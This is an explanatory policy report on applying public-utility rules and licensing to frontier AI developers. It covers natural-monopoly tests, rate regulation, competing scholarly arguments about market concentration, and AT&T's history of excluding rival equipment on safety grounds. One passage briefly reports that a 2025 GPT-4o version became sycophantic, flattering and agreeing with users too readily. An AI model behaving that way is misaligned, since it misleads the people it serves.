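# Public-utility regulation and licensing for a concentrated frontier AI market

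## How utilities and licensed companies are regulated

A public utility is a firm, usually private, that supplies an essential service under special legal duties on price, access and quality. A license is a government's permission to carry on an activity, which it can revoke if the holder breaks the conditions attached. Some American scholars and legislators want to apply one or both to frontier developers, the companies that train AI models at or near the highest capability available. Sitaraman (2026), in *AI as a Public Utility*, asks which layers of the AI industry warrant utility rules and which rules suit each layer. Representative Pramila Jayapal, a Democrat from Washington State, wants every AI company to hold a federal charter, a license attached to the company itself, modeled on the rules for national banks and nuclear materials (Office of Congresswoman Pramila Jayapal, *Jayapal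 Introduces Legislative Framework Establishing National Charter System to Rein in AI*, 2026). Neither regime is law as of December 2026. Jayapal's framework had not been introduced as a bill by 28 November (Broadband Breakfast, *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies*, 2026). A milder House bill, the FRONTIER Act, would require developers to publish information, plan for severe risks, report incidents and accept outside review. It had not yet had a hearing when Saxena (2026) reported on it in September in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*. Londono (2026), writing for the libertarian Cato Institute in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, sees support for heavier rules in the newly elected Congress, but any such law would have to survive a presidential veto.

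Utility law looks relevant because there are so few suppliers. Narechania and Sitaraman (2024), in *An Antimonopoly Approach to Governing Artificial Intelligence*, divide the industry into chips, cloud computing, models and applications. Applications are plentiful, but a small group of large companies controls the technology underneath them, and three firms (Amazon, Google and Microsoft) dominate the cloud. A business that builds its product on another company's model has few alternatives if that company raises its price, lets quality decline or favors its own competing product. A draft bill of June 2026 gives some idea of how few model suppliers there are. It would cover developers of frontier models with at least $500 million in annual revenue. Hendrix (2026), in *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*, notes that this would include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google,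 Meta and xAI, among others.

### Natural monopoly

The economist's usual reason for regulating a utility's price is natural monopoly: a market that one firm can supply at lower total cost than two or more firms could. Write C(q) for what it costs a single firm to produce a quantity q. For two quantities q1 and q2, the formal condition is

C(q1 + q2) < C(q1) + C(q2)

A cost function with this property is called subadditive. Joskow (2007), in *Regulation of Natural Monopoly*, adds that the inequality must hold over the full range of market demand and for any number of firms splitting the output.

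The simplest case is a large fixed cost F plus a constant cost c for each unit. One firm can supply the whole quantity Q for F + cQ. Two firms supply it for 2F + cQ, because each has to build its own network, and the public gains nothing from the second one. Average cost is F/Q + c, which falls toward c as output grows. Economists call this economies of scale. Subadditivity is slightly broader, because one firm can remain cheaper than two even after its average cost starts to rise. In Joskow's example, a firm's total cost is 1 + q². Its average cost is lowest at one unit, but a single firm remains cheaper than two until output reaches about 1.41 units (the square root of 2). At two units, the total cost is 5 with one firm and 4 with two, so the market is no longer a natural monopoly. Rising demand can therefore end a natural monopoly without any change in technology.

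Antitrust law deals poorly with such markets. In the United States, a monopoly is illegal only if a firm gets or keeps it by improper means, and a firm that owns a natural monopoly can outlast its rivals without misbehaving. McNish makes this point in *The Old Natural Monopoly Solution to the New Big Tech Problem* against those who expect lawsuits to solve the problem. He also thinks the textbook test for natural monopoly is too broad. Almost all software has a high fixed cost and a low cost per copy, yet software companies still compete because their products differ. He would apply the test to a particular asset or service, such as an index of the web, and also ask whether customers regard the alternatives as much the same. The next section discusses whether frontier AI would meet either version of the test.

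Utility regulation has never been limited to businesses that economists consider natural monopolies. Sitaraman lists wharves, slaughterhouses, grain elevators and horseshoeing blacksmiths among the businesses that utility principles once governed, and describes the test as one of family resemblance. These businesses typically supply a service that many other activities need, in a market where something weakens competition, such as economies of scale, the cost of switching suppliers, or a network that becomes more valuable as more people join. Joskow is more critical, naming trucking and airlines as industries that had price and entry regulation without plausibly being natural monopolies. Many industries of that kind are no longer regulated in this way.

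### The duties of a utility

Five duties recur across regulated industries, though legislators have combined them differently in each. The Natural Gas Act of 1938 is a convenient example, which the U.S. Supreme Court describes at length in *Federal Power Commission v. Hope Natural Gas Co.* (1944).

- Serving all customers. A utility has to supply anyone in its territory who will pay the approved price, and it may not simply leave. The 1938 Act let the Federal Power Commission order a gas company to extend its lines, and gave the Commission control over the abandonment of a service.
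- Non-discrimination. Similar customers get similar terms, and that includes customers who compete with the utility. The classic grievance is the American railroads' practice of secretly giving preferential rates to big shippers such as Standard Oil, an episode that Tech Policy Press' *Why the cloud should be a public utility* recalls.
- Just and reasonable rates. The Act declared any other rate unlawful and let the Commission fix a lawful one after a hearing.
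- Permission to enter or build. A gas company needed a "certificate of public convenience and necessity" before it could lay a pipeline into a market that another company already served. State commissions put new power stations through a similar procedure today.
- Structural separation. This is a ban on owning businesses at two specified levels of a supply chain. A non-discrimination rule forbids a network owner to favor its own affiliate, while separation leaves it with no affiliate to favor. Jayapal's framework contains one: a company could own AI infrastructure or AI systems, but not both.

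Price regulation is the most laborious of the five and the one people usually have in mind when they object to the whole idea.

### How a commission sets the price

In much of the United States a private electricity company holds a monopoly franchise and a state commission sets its retail prices. The proceeding resembles a trial. Glosser (2026), in *How State Utility Regulators Are Shaping AI Infrastructure Deployment*, describes filings that outside parties test through discovery and testimony, with review by the courts afterwards. Under the traditional method, cost-of-service regulation, the commission first works out how much revenue the company needs in a year:

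Revenue = operating cost + depreciation + taxes + (allowed return × rate base)

The rate base is the invested capital on which the company may earn its allowed return. Since the 1940s American regulators have mostly valued it at what the company prudently spent on its plant, less accumulated depreciation.

A hypothetical utility has $2.0 billion of operating cost, $0.5 billion of depreciation, a rate base of $10 billion, an allowed return of 9% and no taxes. Its return is $0.9 billion, so its revenue requirement is $3.4 billion. If it sells 34 billion units, the average price is 10 cents a unit. The commission decides how to divide the total among households, factories and other customer classes. If the company builds nothing new, after a year the rate base shrinks to $9.5 billion and the price falls to just under 9.9 cents. If the same $10 billion had gone into machines that wear out in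 five years, depreciation would be $2 billion and the initial price about 14.4 cents.

The commission can disallow a cost it finds unreasonable, and the shareholders then bear it. Regulators compare a company's fuel bills and wages with those of its peers, hire outside experts, and send accountants to examine its books. Joskow's examples of what they look for include baseball tickets for the chief executive's family and a large fleet of corporate jets. He writes that the basic weakness of this method is that the firm always knows more about its own costs than the regulator does. A second weakness is that the formula allows a profit on capital but not on operating costs. A utility that can raise money at 7% and earn 9% on it therefore gains $20 million a year from every extra $1 billion of capital it persuades the commission to accept. Economists call the resulting preference for capital the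 Averch–Johnson effect.

The main alternative is a price cap. The regulator sets a maximum price for several years, often letting it rise with inflation minus a set percentage for expected productivity gains, and the firm keeps whatever it saves by cutting costs. Suppose our utility has a flat cap of 10 cents and its managers cut operating costs by $0.3 billion a year while sales hold steady. Profit rises by $0.3 billion a year until the next review, when the regulator can lower the cap and pass the saving on to customers. Price caps differ from cost-of-service regulation in degree, since cost-of-service prices also stay fixed between rate cases, sometimes for years, but a cap is designed to reward savings. Because skipping maintenance or safety tests raises profit just as better management does, a regulator who uses a cap needs separate standards for quality and safety.

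The Constitution's protection of private property limits how low a regulator can set the price. Utilities long argued that a rate could be so low that it amounted to confiscation. The leading case concerned Hope Natural Gas, a West Virginia gas producer that the Federal Power Commission ordered to cut its rates by at least $3.6 million a year. The commission valued Hope's interstate property at $33.7 million, based on actual cost, and allowed a return of 6.5%, or about $2.2 million. Hope wanted at least 8% on $66 million, a valuation that started from the cost of rebuilding the property. An appeals court sided with the company.

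The U.S. Supreme Court reversed that decision in January 1944. It held that in reviewing a rate order, "it is the result reached not the method employed which is controlling". Shareholders' return should match returns on investments of corresponding risk and be enough to keep the company's finances sound and attract capital. The Constitution requires no more than the Act did. Regulation does not guarantee a profit, and whoever challenges an order carries a heavy burden of proof. Hope's owners had already done well, receiving more than $97 million in dividends over four decades on stock for which they had put in about $17 million. The test sets a low minimum return that depends on risk. Hope was an established business with captive markets. An AI developer whose product may be obsolete within a year could use the same test to demand a far higher return, and a commission would have few comparable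 companies to check the claim against.

### Licenses

Under a licensing regime, nobody may carry on the activity without permission. An applicant has to produce evidence, typically about its owners, finances, competence and safety arrangements, and the authority then refuses the license or grants it with conditions. The main effect is to shift the burden of proof. Under ordinary liability law, someone has to show that a company caused harm, whereas a license applicant has to show beforehand that it can avoid causing harm.

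License conditions apply for as long as the license lasts, so the authority needs inspectors and records. When it finds a breach, it can order a correction, suspend the license until the holder complies, or revoke it. Jayapal's framework has most of these parts. Charters would come up for reapproval every ten years, executives would certify compliance each quarter under penalty of perjury, and federal inspectors could order an emergency shutdown. The last resort would be loss of the charter, which Common Dreams' *Under Jayapal Bill, Every AI Company Would Need a Public Charter* describes as in effect a corporate death penalty.

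A government can also stop a product without a licensing law. In June 2026, the US Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic suspend access to its newest models, then lifted the restriction within weeks after informal negotiations. In *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt*, Ramzanali and Lenhart (2026), who favor a new expert agency, cite the criticism that such interventions are less transparent, accountable and stable than a statute. A licensing statute would at least define breaches in advance and specify who hears appeals.

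Licenses differ in what they apply to. The US Federal Aviation Administration uses four kinds at once, and each has a possible counterpart in AI.

| The license attaches to | In aviation | In AI | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| A company | The airline's operating certificate | A charter for the developer | A competent company can still release a dangerous model |
| A facility | The airport's certificate | A license for a data center that trains large models | Someone can copy the model and run it elsewhere |
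| A product | The certificate for an aircraft design | Pre-release approval, which forbids the release of a particular model until an authority clears it | The developer can use the model internally before applying |
| A user | The pilot's certificate | Permission to use a model's hazardous functions | The developer's own conduct |

Proposals often combine licensing of companies with approval of individual systems. Jayapal's would charter the company and also require federal approval of each high-risk system. The effect of revocation depends on which of the two is revoked. An aviation authority that withdraws approval from an aircraft design can ground the aircraft, and an AI regulator could likewise order a developer to switch off a model that runs only on the developer's computers. The regulator could do little about an open-weight model, whose trained parameters are public, because anyone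 with the hardware may already have a copy.

### Market power and hazard

Utility law is meant to stop a supplier with market power from overcharging, neglecting or playing favorites among customers who cannot avoid it. Licensing addresses hazards, which often endanger people who are not customers. The National's *Why the hubbub about AI is nothing new* (2026) explains such hazards using the work of the economist Arthur Cecil Pigou, who wrote about harms that a business causes but does not pay for, such as factory smoke drifting over nearby homes. Competition does not solve this problem, since ten factories may well produce more smoke than one, and if clean chimneys are expensive, an owner who installs them loses business to owners who don't.

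Utility regulation and licensing can therefore exist without each other. Until Congress deregulated American airlines in 1978, a federal board controlled their fares and routes. That board no longer exists and airlines set their own fares, but they still need safety certificates. Telegraph companies, by contrast, had utility duties but hardly any capacity to injure the public. A nuclear power station owned by a regulated electricity company falls under both kinds of law, with one authority overseeing its safety and usually another regulating what customers pay.

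The certificate of public convenience and necessity is a tool of utility regulation that looks like a license. But regulators grant it based on whether the market needs another supplier, so they can refuse a safe one. A hazard license should in principle go to every applicant who meets the standard. An AI charter could work either way, depending on whether its rules let the authority consider how many companies already hold one.

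A safety license can also push a concentrated market closer to the condition that justifies utility regulation. The cost of getting a license is largely fixed, because an applicant pays for much the same tests and paperwork whether it has a thousand customers or a hundred million. This raises F in the cost function above, which increases the advantage of being the only firm.

The duties can also conflict, because a utility must keep serving its customers and a licensing authority must be able to make a company stop. When a small bank fails, regulators can usually move its depositors to another bank over a weekend. But if hospitals or power grids depend on a single licensed supplier, revoking its license harms them too, and a regulator who knows this will hesitate to revoke it.

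## Whether frontier AI is a natural monopoly

A frontier developer spends heavily to train a model but very little to answer each question with it. Railroads and gas pipelines have a similar cost structure, and several scholars have concluded that one AI company, or a very small number, will supply everyone. They are probably right that a single developer would be cheaper than several. But several do compete, and much of the debate is about whether customers gain more from having a choice than the developers spend duplicating each other's work.

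### Reasons to expect one supplier

The legal scholar Tejas Narechania set out the case for natural monopoly in *Machine Learning as Natural Monopoly* (2022), which Goldstein and Salib quote at length and dispute in *AI Is not a Natural Monopoly* (2026). Training takes an enormous amount of computation and a query takes little, so the average cost of a query falls as more people use the system. Narechania added that the first company in a market sees what real customers ask for before any rival does. It can train on that information, improve the product and attract more customers, who then supply more data. He conceded that developing software is cheap compared with building power plants and a grid, so competition among software companies wastes less than competition among utilities would. He also conceded that several products can share one market if they differ enough.

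Vipra and Korinek (2023), in *Market Concentration Implications of Foundation Models*, applied similar reasoning to foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind products such as ChatGPT. They added economies of scope: one company can produce several models for different uses more cheaply than several companies can. Limited supplies of computing power, data and experienced engineers also favored companies that already had them. But they expected a natural monopoly only among the most capable models. They saw intense competition behind the frontier, much of it from open-weight models. They recommended antitrust enforcement to keep the frontier market open to newcomers, and suggested that the leading developers might need utility-style rules on price, quality and equal access. As of December 2026, no American law regulates model developers in that way.

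*Evaluating Natural Monopoly Conditions in the AI Foundation Model Market*, a 2024 study by Schmid, Sytsma and Shenk for the research organization RAND, uses five criteria: a homogeneous product, economies of scale, sunk costs, network effects and economies of scope. A sunk cost is one that a company cannot recover by leaving the market. Sunk costs discourage entry because a newcomer has to expect companies that have already paid them to keep selling at any price above their running costs. Much of the cost of a training run is sunk, whereas a developer that gives up can at least sell its chips. The study counts computing equipment, training data and research as fixed costs, and treats the computation needed to answer queries as a less significant variable cost. That last judgment matters a lot to the analysis, and the figures that Goldstein and Salib use are evidence against it.

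Korinek and Vipra (2024), in *Concentrating Intelligence*, revised their 2023 paper after the market had changed almost completely. In September 2023, they had described OpenAI's GPT-4 as well ahead of every other model. By September 2024, 14 companies had produced models that scored above the original GPT-4 on LMSYS, a leaderboard based on users' votes between two models' answers to the same request. Elon Musk's xAI had reached third place within 17 months of its founding. Pricing seemed close to Bertrand competition, in which companies with near-identical products undercut each other until the price barely covers the cost of supplying one more unit.

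Korinek and Vipra still expected problems with competition, because many digital platforms also began with fierce competition and heavy losses, until the losses became unsustainable and one or a few survivors started to collect monopoly profits. Spending on computation for frontier models had roughly tripled every year for 15 years, and as that cost rises, a market of a given size can support fewer developers. The market is also growing, and they considered it unclear whether the market or the cost would grow faster. Some companies had already stopped competing. Microsoft hired most of the staff of the startup Inflection AI in a deal that included a $650 million license, and Amazon and Google made similar arrangements with Adept and Character.ai. Korinek and Vipra also described an "intelligence feedback loop", in which a developer uses its best model to build the next one faster than its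 rivals can.

### Reasons to expect several

Goldstein and Salib argue that nearly matching the best model is cheap for anyone willing to wait a few months. They cite an estimate by the research group Epoch AI that better techniques halve the cost of training every eight months. If the cost of laying railroad track had fallen that fast, they write, a competitor could have copied the first railroad a few years later for much less, and the railroad monopoly would have been less of a problem.

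They also rely on scaling laws, the observed relationship between training computation and model quality. The relationship is a power law, so each further improvement takes much more computation. Suppose, for illustration, that a model's error falls with the tenth root of training computation. A company with a tenth of the leader's computation has about 26% more error. To halve its own error, the leader needs about a thousand times as much computation.

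Epoch's estimate and the growth in frontier spending together give an idea of how much less a follower pays than the leader. If the leader's costs triple every year while the cost of reaching any given level of capability halves every eight months, a company six months behind pays about a third of what the leader currently pays, and a company one year behind pays about a ninth. Even a third of the leader's cost is more than most companies can raise.

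The main example is DeepSeek, a Chinese developer. OpenAI has said that GPT-4 cost more than $100 million to train. In late 2024 DeepSeek reported that it had trained V3, a considerably better model, for a little over $5 million. By Epoch's estimate, the cost would have fallen to about $16 million by then. DeepSeek may have been unusually efficient, but critics point out that its figure leaves out the research needed to learn how to train such a model. Goldstein and Salib reply that OpenAI's figure leaves out the same kind of cost, and that now the research exists, anyone can train a similar model for about $5 million. This is a good answer for companies that are content to follow, but somebody still has to pay for the research they copy.

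A small difference in quality can also matter more to a customer than a scaling law suggests. A model that gets each step of a task right 99% of the time will finish a 100-step task without a mistake about 37% of the time. At 98% per step, the figure is 13%. Customers with long tasks may therefore pay a large premium for a slightly better model rather than accept the follower's discount.

On user data, Goldstein and Salib argue that the technology has changed since Narechania wrote. Developers used to improve models mainly by training them to predict more human-written text. Since late 2024 they have relied increasingly on reinforcement learning, in which a model makes many attempts at problems whose answers are easy to check, such as mathematics problems, and training strengthens whatever led to correct answers. Progress then depends on engineers who can devise good problems and simulated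 environments, and little on the number of customers. Too much training on customers' preferences can also do harm. In 2025, for example, a version of OpenAI's GPT-4o became sycophantic, flattering users and agreeing with them too readily.

Unlike a social network, a chatbot does not become more useful to one person because others join. Korinek and Vipra largely agree. They consider user data a real advantage but not the main source of improvement. They cite work by the economist Joshua Gans showing that a company that is behind can benefit if additional data loses its value quickly enough. Goldstein and Salib leave open the possibility that developers may have to collect experience from real workplaces to teach models a job such as an electrician's, which might give an advantage to a company with many business customers. They doubt it, partly because the developer might have to pay the electrician,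 who would then be more of a hired teacher than a customer.

Their remaining argument about demand is that AI products differ. Some people prefer Claude's manner to ChatGPT's, and one model may be better at programming while another is better at mathematics, so customers may pay for both. The LMSYS scores support this idea less. In September 2024 users would have preferred the top model to the fifth-ranked one in only 57% of comparisons, and Korinek and Vipra concluded that the leading models were close substitutes. By the same formula, the top model would have beaten the original GPT-4, then 18 months old, just 68% of the time. Votes on everyday requests probably understate differences on difficult work, because almost any recent model can handle simple tasks such as planning a holiday.

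The argument from followers and the argument from differentiation weaken each other somewhat. Cheap followers limit what the leader can charge only if customers regard the followers' models as good substitutes for the leader's. To the extent that products differ, several companies can survive, but each has more freedom to raise its price.

### What a second developer costs

Goldstein and Salib also argue that training is inexpensive compared with the size of the market. They put the cost of training a model like GPT-5 at about $1 billion, based on outside speculation, and the cost of answering ChatGPT users' questions at roughly $5 billion. They expected OpenAI's revenue in 2025 to exceed $13 billion. They conclude that fixed costs are too low to keep competitors out of a market where $6 billion of spending brings in more than $10 billion.

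That shows a company could afford to enter. But the textbook test for a natural monopoly is whether costs are subadditive, meaning that one company can supply the whole market for less than two or more could. On these figures, the market passes. One developer serving everyone would spend $1 billion on training and $5 billion on answering questions, for a total of $6 billion. Two developers splitting the customers would spend $2 billion on training and the same $5 billion on answers, for a total of $7 billion, or about 17% more. Four developers, roughly the number that Goldstein and Salib count at the frontier, would spend $9 billion, or 50% more than one.

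The cost of a single training run is also a narrow measure of fixed cost. Korinek and Vipra note that estimates usually cover only the final run and omit trial runs. A 2024 press report cited by Goldstein and Salib put OpenAI's combined training and running costs at up to $7 billion for that year. If running costs were $5 billion of this, training was $2 billion. A much broader measure counts all spending except running costs. Goldstein and Salib say that frontier developers operate at a loss. If OpenAI therefore spent at least its expected 2025 revenue of $13 billion, subtracting the same $5 billion in running costs leaves at least $8 billion. Much of that was presumably research, but it also includes marketing and other expenses. The table shows the results under each assumption, with running costs at $5 billion throughout.

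| What counts as fixed cost | Fixed cost per developer | Total, one developer | Total, two developers | Added cost | Cut in running costs that would pay for it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One large training run | $1 billion | $6 billion | $7 billion | 17% | 20% |
| All training, from the 2024 report | $2 billion | $7 billion | $9 billion | 29% | 40% |
| Everything except running costs | $8 billion | $13 billion | $21 billion | 62% | Not possible |

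These figures mix different years and are rough. But the percentages depend only on the ratio of fixed to running costs, so they stay the same if both grow at the same rate.

The last column compares the waste with the benefits of competition. In the first row, the second training run pays for itself if competition leads both companies to cut their running costs by a fifth. Korinek and Vipra report that the cost of a given amount of output from OpenAI's GPT-4 series fell by 92% in less than 18 months. Competition would need to account for only a small part of that fall to justify the extra billion. Some of the fall would have happened anyway, because a monopolist also earns more when its costs fall.

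In the bottom row, a second research program costs more than all the answers put together, so savings from cheaper answers cannot cover it. The case for competition then depends on it producing better models. Goldstein and Salib argue that it would, because leading researchers disagree deeply about how to improve AI, and the only way to find out who is right is to let many companies bet on different methods. On this view, two research programs are not really duplicates, and the 62% figure overstates the waste. They oppose utility regulation of AI largely because they expect it to end these bets. Outsiders can't easily judge how much of the research overlaps.

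The number of companies a market can support may differ from the number worth having. On the first set of figures, $13 billion of revenue leaves $8 billion after $5 billion of running costs, enough for eight companies to pay for a $1 billion training run each. If they undercut each other until total revenue falls to $8 billion, the market can support only three, and at $6.5 billion only one. Prices that barely cover running costs are therefore good evidence of competition today and a reason to expect some of the competitors to leave. The number also depends on how fast the market grows relative to training costs. If the money left after running costs doubles from $8 billion while the cost of a training run triples, the market can support five companies instead of eight.

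### McNish's test for utility treatment

McNish considers the textbook test too broad and would regulate an asset as a utility only if it meets five conditions. He had in mind Google's index of the web and Facebook's store of user posts, but the conditions are general enough to apply to an AI model.

His first condition is economies of scale that never run out. These can come from falling average cost, or from network effects that customers cannot escape by using several services at once. A model's average cost does fall with output, but how much it falls again depends on what counts as fixed cost. If a developer with $1 billion of fixed cost and $5 billion of running cost doubles its output, its average cost falls by about 8%. With $8 billion of fixed cost and the same running cost, it falls by about 31%. The next condition is low differentiation, for which the evidence is mixed. The leading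 models are probably close substitutes for routine requests, but less so for difficult work.

The asset also has to be separable from the rest of the business. Developers already sell other companies access to their models to build products on, but separating out the model itself would be harder. A model becomes outdated within months, so a utility that owned only the trained model would soon have nothing worth regulating. It would also need the researchers and computers that produce the next model, and those make up most of the company. McNish is wary of separations in general. He writes that opening up the American telephone network greatly improved service, but that a similar policy for the electricity grid brought periodic coordination crises and no noticeable gain.

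Frontier models do not meet his condition that a monopoly be lasting. He wants regulators to watch an apparent monopoly for some time before they act, since new technology often removes it. Microsoft's control of computer operating systems looked threatening in the late 1990s and then eroded. While his article was in press, AI products changed the market for internet search. GPT-4's technical lead lasted less than two years, and no developer has since held a lead long enough to meet his condition.

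The last condition is a compelling social purpose. McNish thinks that lower prices alone will almost never be enough, and that a long-standing soft-drink monopoly would not qualify. He accepts search engines and social networks because they influence what people read and how they vote, and a chatbot with hundreds of millions of users could qualify on similar grounds. Safety is also a compelling purpose, but his remedy of giving every competitor access to the shared asset on equal terms would not by itself make a dangerous model safer.

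### Evidence from the market

The best evidence so far against a natural monopoly is that leading in one generation of models has not guaranteed leading in the next. According to Goldstein and Salib, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI have each had a plausible claim to the best model at some point in the past two or three years. In 2017, Google had just invented the transformer, the design behind today's language models, and had more money and computers than any startup. It looked like the obvious winner, but OpenAI and Anthropic overtook it.

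The rankings are a weaker guide to customers' choices, which change more slowly. At the end of 2023, products based on OpenAI's models, sold by OpenAI and Microsoft, accounted for 69% of spending on generative AI. OpenAI still had a significant lead in users and revenue in September 2024, after its technical lead had disappeared. ChatGPT had about 900 million weekly users in February 2026. Korinek and Vipra expect habit to protect a dominant company even when a rival's product is just as good.

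The delay before open-weight models catch up indicates how long a leader can charge extra for capabilities that nobody offers free. Goldstein and Salib put it at about six months. Such estimates come from benchmarks, which cannot show whether a model that matches an earlier leader on a test also matches it at a customer's actual work. The supply of open-weight models could also shrink. Meta released its Llama models free because it earns its money from advertising and giving them away did not undercut its business, but it has no obligation to continue. A regulator who counted on open-weight models to keep prices down would be relying on decisions that a few companies can reverse.

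Prices have fallen steeply. During 2025, the price of OpenAI's leading model fell from $10 per million input tokens for o3 to $1.25 for the more capable GPT-5 (a token is a short piece of text, often part of a word). A monopolist would have had little reason to pass on so much of the saving. But the price of a finished task may have fallen less, because models that reason at length use many more tokens. There are also some signs that developers have charged less than it costs them to answer users' questions. Investors who cover such losses may be paying for growth in a competitive market, or they may hope to outlast their rivals and raise prices later. Predatory pricing of this second kind, which Vipra and Korinek warned about in 2023, is hard to distinguish from ordinary competition until the rivals have left the market.

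Revenue suggests that the market has at least two strong sellers. Goldstein and Salib cite a March 2026 report that OpenAI's annualized revenue was above $25 billion and that Anthropic was narrowing the gap. This is evidence against a monopoly by one company, but it does not show whether a third or fourth can keep up. High revenue also does not prove market power. Goldstein and Salib imagine a world in 2045 where four AI companies each take in $10 trillion a year and keep 1% of it, about the profit margin of an American grocery store, because competition keeps prices close to the cost of electricity and computation.

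Investment is even harder to interpret. In February 2026 OpenAI announced a funding round of $110 billion and Anthropic one of $30 billion. Sums like these show that a challenger can raise money, and also how much it now needs. They do not show how much of the cost is fixed, since a developer can use much of the same equipment to train a model or to answer customers' questions. Investors may also be hoping for a monopoly. According to Korinek and Vipra, the hope of monopoly profits drew so many companies into the early platform markets.

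### AI that speeds up AI research

The feedback loop that Korinek and Vipra describe could make past changes of leader a poor guide to future ones. If a developer's internal model is better than its rivals' internal models, its programmers work faster and its next model arrives sooner. Korinek and Vipra expect that the leader may keep extending its lead, as long as further progress does not become harder too quickly. In the extreme case, a model that could improve itself without human help would give its owner a large monopoly. Goldstein and Salib do not address this possibility in their argument for continued competition.

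The loop could widen the gap in quality between two developers without widening the gap in time. Suppose both follow the same path, with one three months behind the other. The first generation of models takes a year to build, and each generation helps researchers build the next in 20% less time. The follower gets the same help as the leader once it has built the same model, so it stays exactly three months behind. Three months is a quarter of the time needed to build the first generation, but the eighth takes only about two and a half months. By then the follower is more than a whole generation behind, and its product is much worse compared with the leader's than it was at the start.

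The argument that followers can catch up cheaply is weaker if it relies on measuring their delay in months, because the harm from a delay depends on how fast models improve. A six-month delay could put a company out of business if models improve very fast, even though it would matter little if they improved slowly.

The delay itself grows only if the leader has an advantage that the follower does not get when it reaches the same stage. The leader might use its profits to buy more computing power, or keep its best model to itself so that rivals cannot use or study it. Copying shortens the delay. The loop may also be weak if researchers spend most of their time waiting for experiments to run, because a model that writes code faster does not supply more chips.

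Public rankings would be slow to reveal any of this because they compare released models, while the loop depends on the models developers use internally. A regulator who wanted early warning of a lasting monopoly would need to know how far each developer's internal models are ahead of its public ones and how much of the research those internal models are doing.

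## The telephone monopoly and safety as a reason to exclude rivals

A dominant AI developer might one day argue that competitors should stay out of its market because their products are unsafe. The American Telephone and Telegraph Company (AT&T), which owned most of the American telephone network, made that argument about telephones for more than fifty years. It barred customers from attaching other companies' equipment, saying that a faulty device could disrupt the network or injure the people who repaired it. The danger was real in principle, and in the 1970s the government dealt with it by publishing a technical standard that any manufacturer could meet.

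### AT&T's bargain

AT&T grew out of the company that held Alexander Graham Bell's patents. After the patents expired in the 1890s, thousands of independent telephone companies opened, and by 1907 they were nearly as large combined as the Bell system. Some towns had several networks whose customers could not call each other. AT&T bought many of its competitors, and the federal government considered an antitrust suit. In December 1913 Nathan Kingsbury, an AT&T vice president, offered the Attorney General a settlement now known as the Kingsbury Commitment. AT&T would sell its controlling stake in the telegraph company Western Union, connect independent companies to its long-distance lines, and stop buying competing telephone companies without federal approval. In return, it kept the rest of its system. In 1921 Congress made it easier for AT&T to buy competitors again.

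The Communications Act of 1934 put interstate telephone service under a new regulator, the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), and left local rates to the states. *North Carolina Utilities Commission v. Federal Communications Commission* (1977), a decision by the federal appeals court for the Fourth Circuit, sets out the main duties. A telephone company had to file its prices and conditions with the FCC in documents called tariffs. The terms had to be reasonable and non-discriminatory, as is usual for utilities, and the FCC could strike out a term and write its own.

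AT&T got a market with few competitors. In *Litton Systems, Inc. v. American Telephone and Telegraph Company*, the appeals judge Oakes (1983) writes that AT&T had an absolute monopoly of long-distance service before 1956, and of local service in areas with over 80% of the country's telephones. Regulators considered this perfectly lawful. AT&T also had a monopoly of telephones and office switchboards, which had a weaker legal basis. After Bell's patents expired, AT&T kept this monopoly by cutting off customers who attached anyone else's equipment. State regulators and later the FCC allowed this because they thought it necessary to keep the network safe.

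### The ban on foreign attachments

AT&T's tariffs had prohibited "foreign attachments" since 1911. According to History of Computer Communications, a website about the industry, the company thought the ban applied even to a plastic cover on the directory in a public telephone booth.

The Hush-A-Phone was a cup that snapped onto a telephone so that people nearby could not overhear the speaker. Its manufacturer, which had sold it since 1921, complained to the FCC in 1948 that AT&T was telling dealers and customers that the tariffs forbade the device. The FCC heard final arguments in 1951 and ruled for AT&T more than four years later. It found that the cup did no physical damage to the telephone system. But when a speaker pressed it tightly against the face, the voice at the other end was fainter and somewhat distorted, and the FCC counted this as harm to the public.

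A federal appeals court overturned the ruling. Bazelon (1956), in *Hush-a-phone Corporation v. United States of America*, pointed out that a customer could produce the same muffled sound by cupping a hand around the mouthpiece, which AT&T did not object to. Either way, only the two people on the call would notice. He wrote that customers had a right to use their telephones in ways that were "privately beneficial without being publicly detrimental". In a footnote, he also called the procedure inherently unfair, because AT&T could sell its own devices until the FCC ordered it to stop, while Hush-A-Phone needed the FCC's permission before it could sell a competing one. He added that the long delay made this worse.

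The FCC then told AT&T to allow any device that did not harm its employees, its facilities or other users. AT&T rewrote the tariff but continued to use it to ban most equipment, including the Carterfone. Thomas Carter, a Texas inventor, had designed the device to link two-way radios to the telephone network. An operator placed an ordinary handset in the Carterfone's cradle, and the device relayed the conversation without being wired to the telephone line. Carter's company sold about 3,500 of them between 1959 and 1966. The FCC's hearing examiner found only one trivial incident and ruled for Carter, but he would have kept the general ban because he feared other devices might do serious harm.

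The full commission went further in June 1968. AT&T had argued that a company responsible for the network must control every part of it. Otherwise, it said, nobody would be clearly responsible for a failure, and the makers of attachments would resist improvements that made their products obsolete. Writing for the commission, Johnson (1968) rejected both claims in *Use of the Carterfone Device in Message Toll Telephone Service*. AT&T could set reasonable standards for attachments and revise them as it improved the network, and the owner of an outdated device would have to rebuild it or stop using it. The tariff was unlawful because it barred harmless devices along with harmful ones. AT&T could not claim as an excuse that it hadn't known the Carterfone was harmless, because it would have barred the device anyway.

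### AT&T's protective box

In January 1969, AT&T replaced the ban with a rule that customers could connect other companies' equipment only through a "protective connecting arrangement", a box that AT&T supplied, installed and maintained at the customer's expense. The FCC let the new tariff take effect without approving it and commissioned a study from the National Academy of Sciences. Oakes recounts that the Academy found that attachments could harm the network and that the box was a suitable protection. The Academy thought a properly enforced certification program could also work, but that a public agency should run it.

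The box let competitors into the market but made their equipment more expensive to use. Litton, which sold office telephone systems and later sued AT&T, argued that the box cost more than renting a telephone from AT&T, so nobody could profitably sell telephones to households. AT&T was also inconsistent about which equipment needed the box for safety. Two Atlanta hotels had the same brand of switchboard, but AT&T required the box only at the hotel that had bought its switchboard directly from the manufacturer, and not at the one that leased from AT&T.

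Litton's strongest evidence came from AT&T's own files. A 1971 report, apparently by one of AT&T's representatives on an FCC advisory committee, said that telephone companies found it "virtually impossible to cite cases of harm". In 1968, an internal task force had called the box redundant and an artificial barrier to customers who wanted their own equipment. The jury found that AT&T had opposed certification in bad faith and set damages at about $92 million, which antitrust law tripled. The appeals court upheld the verdict.

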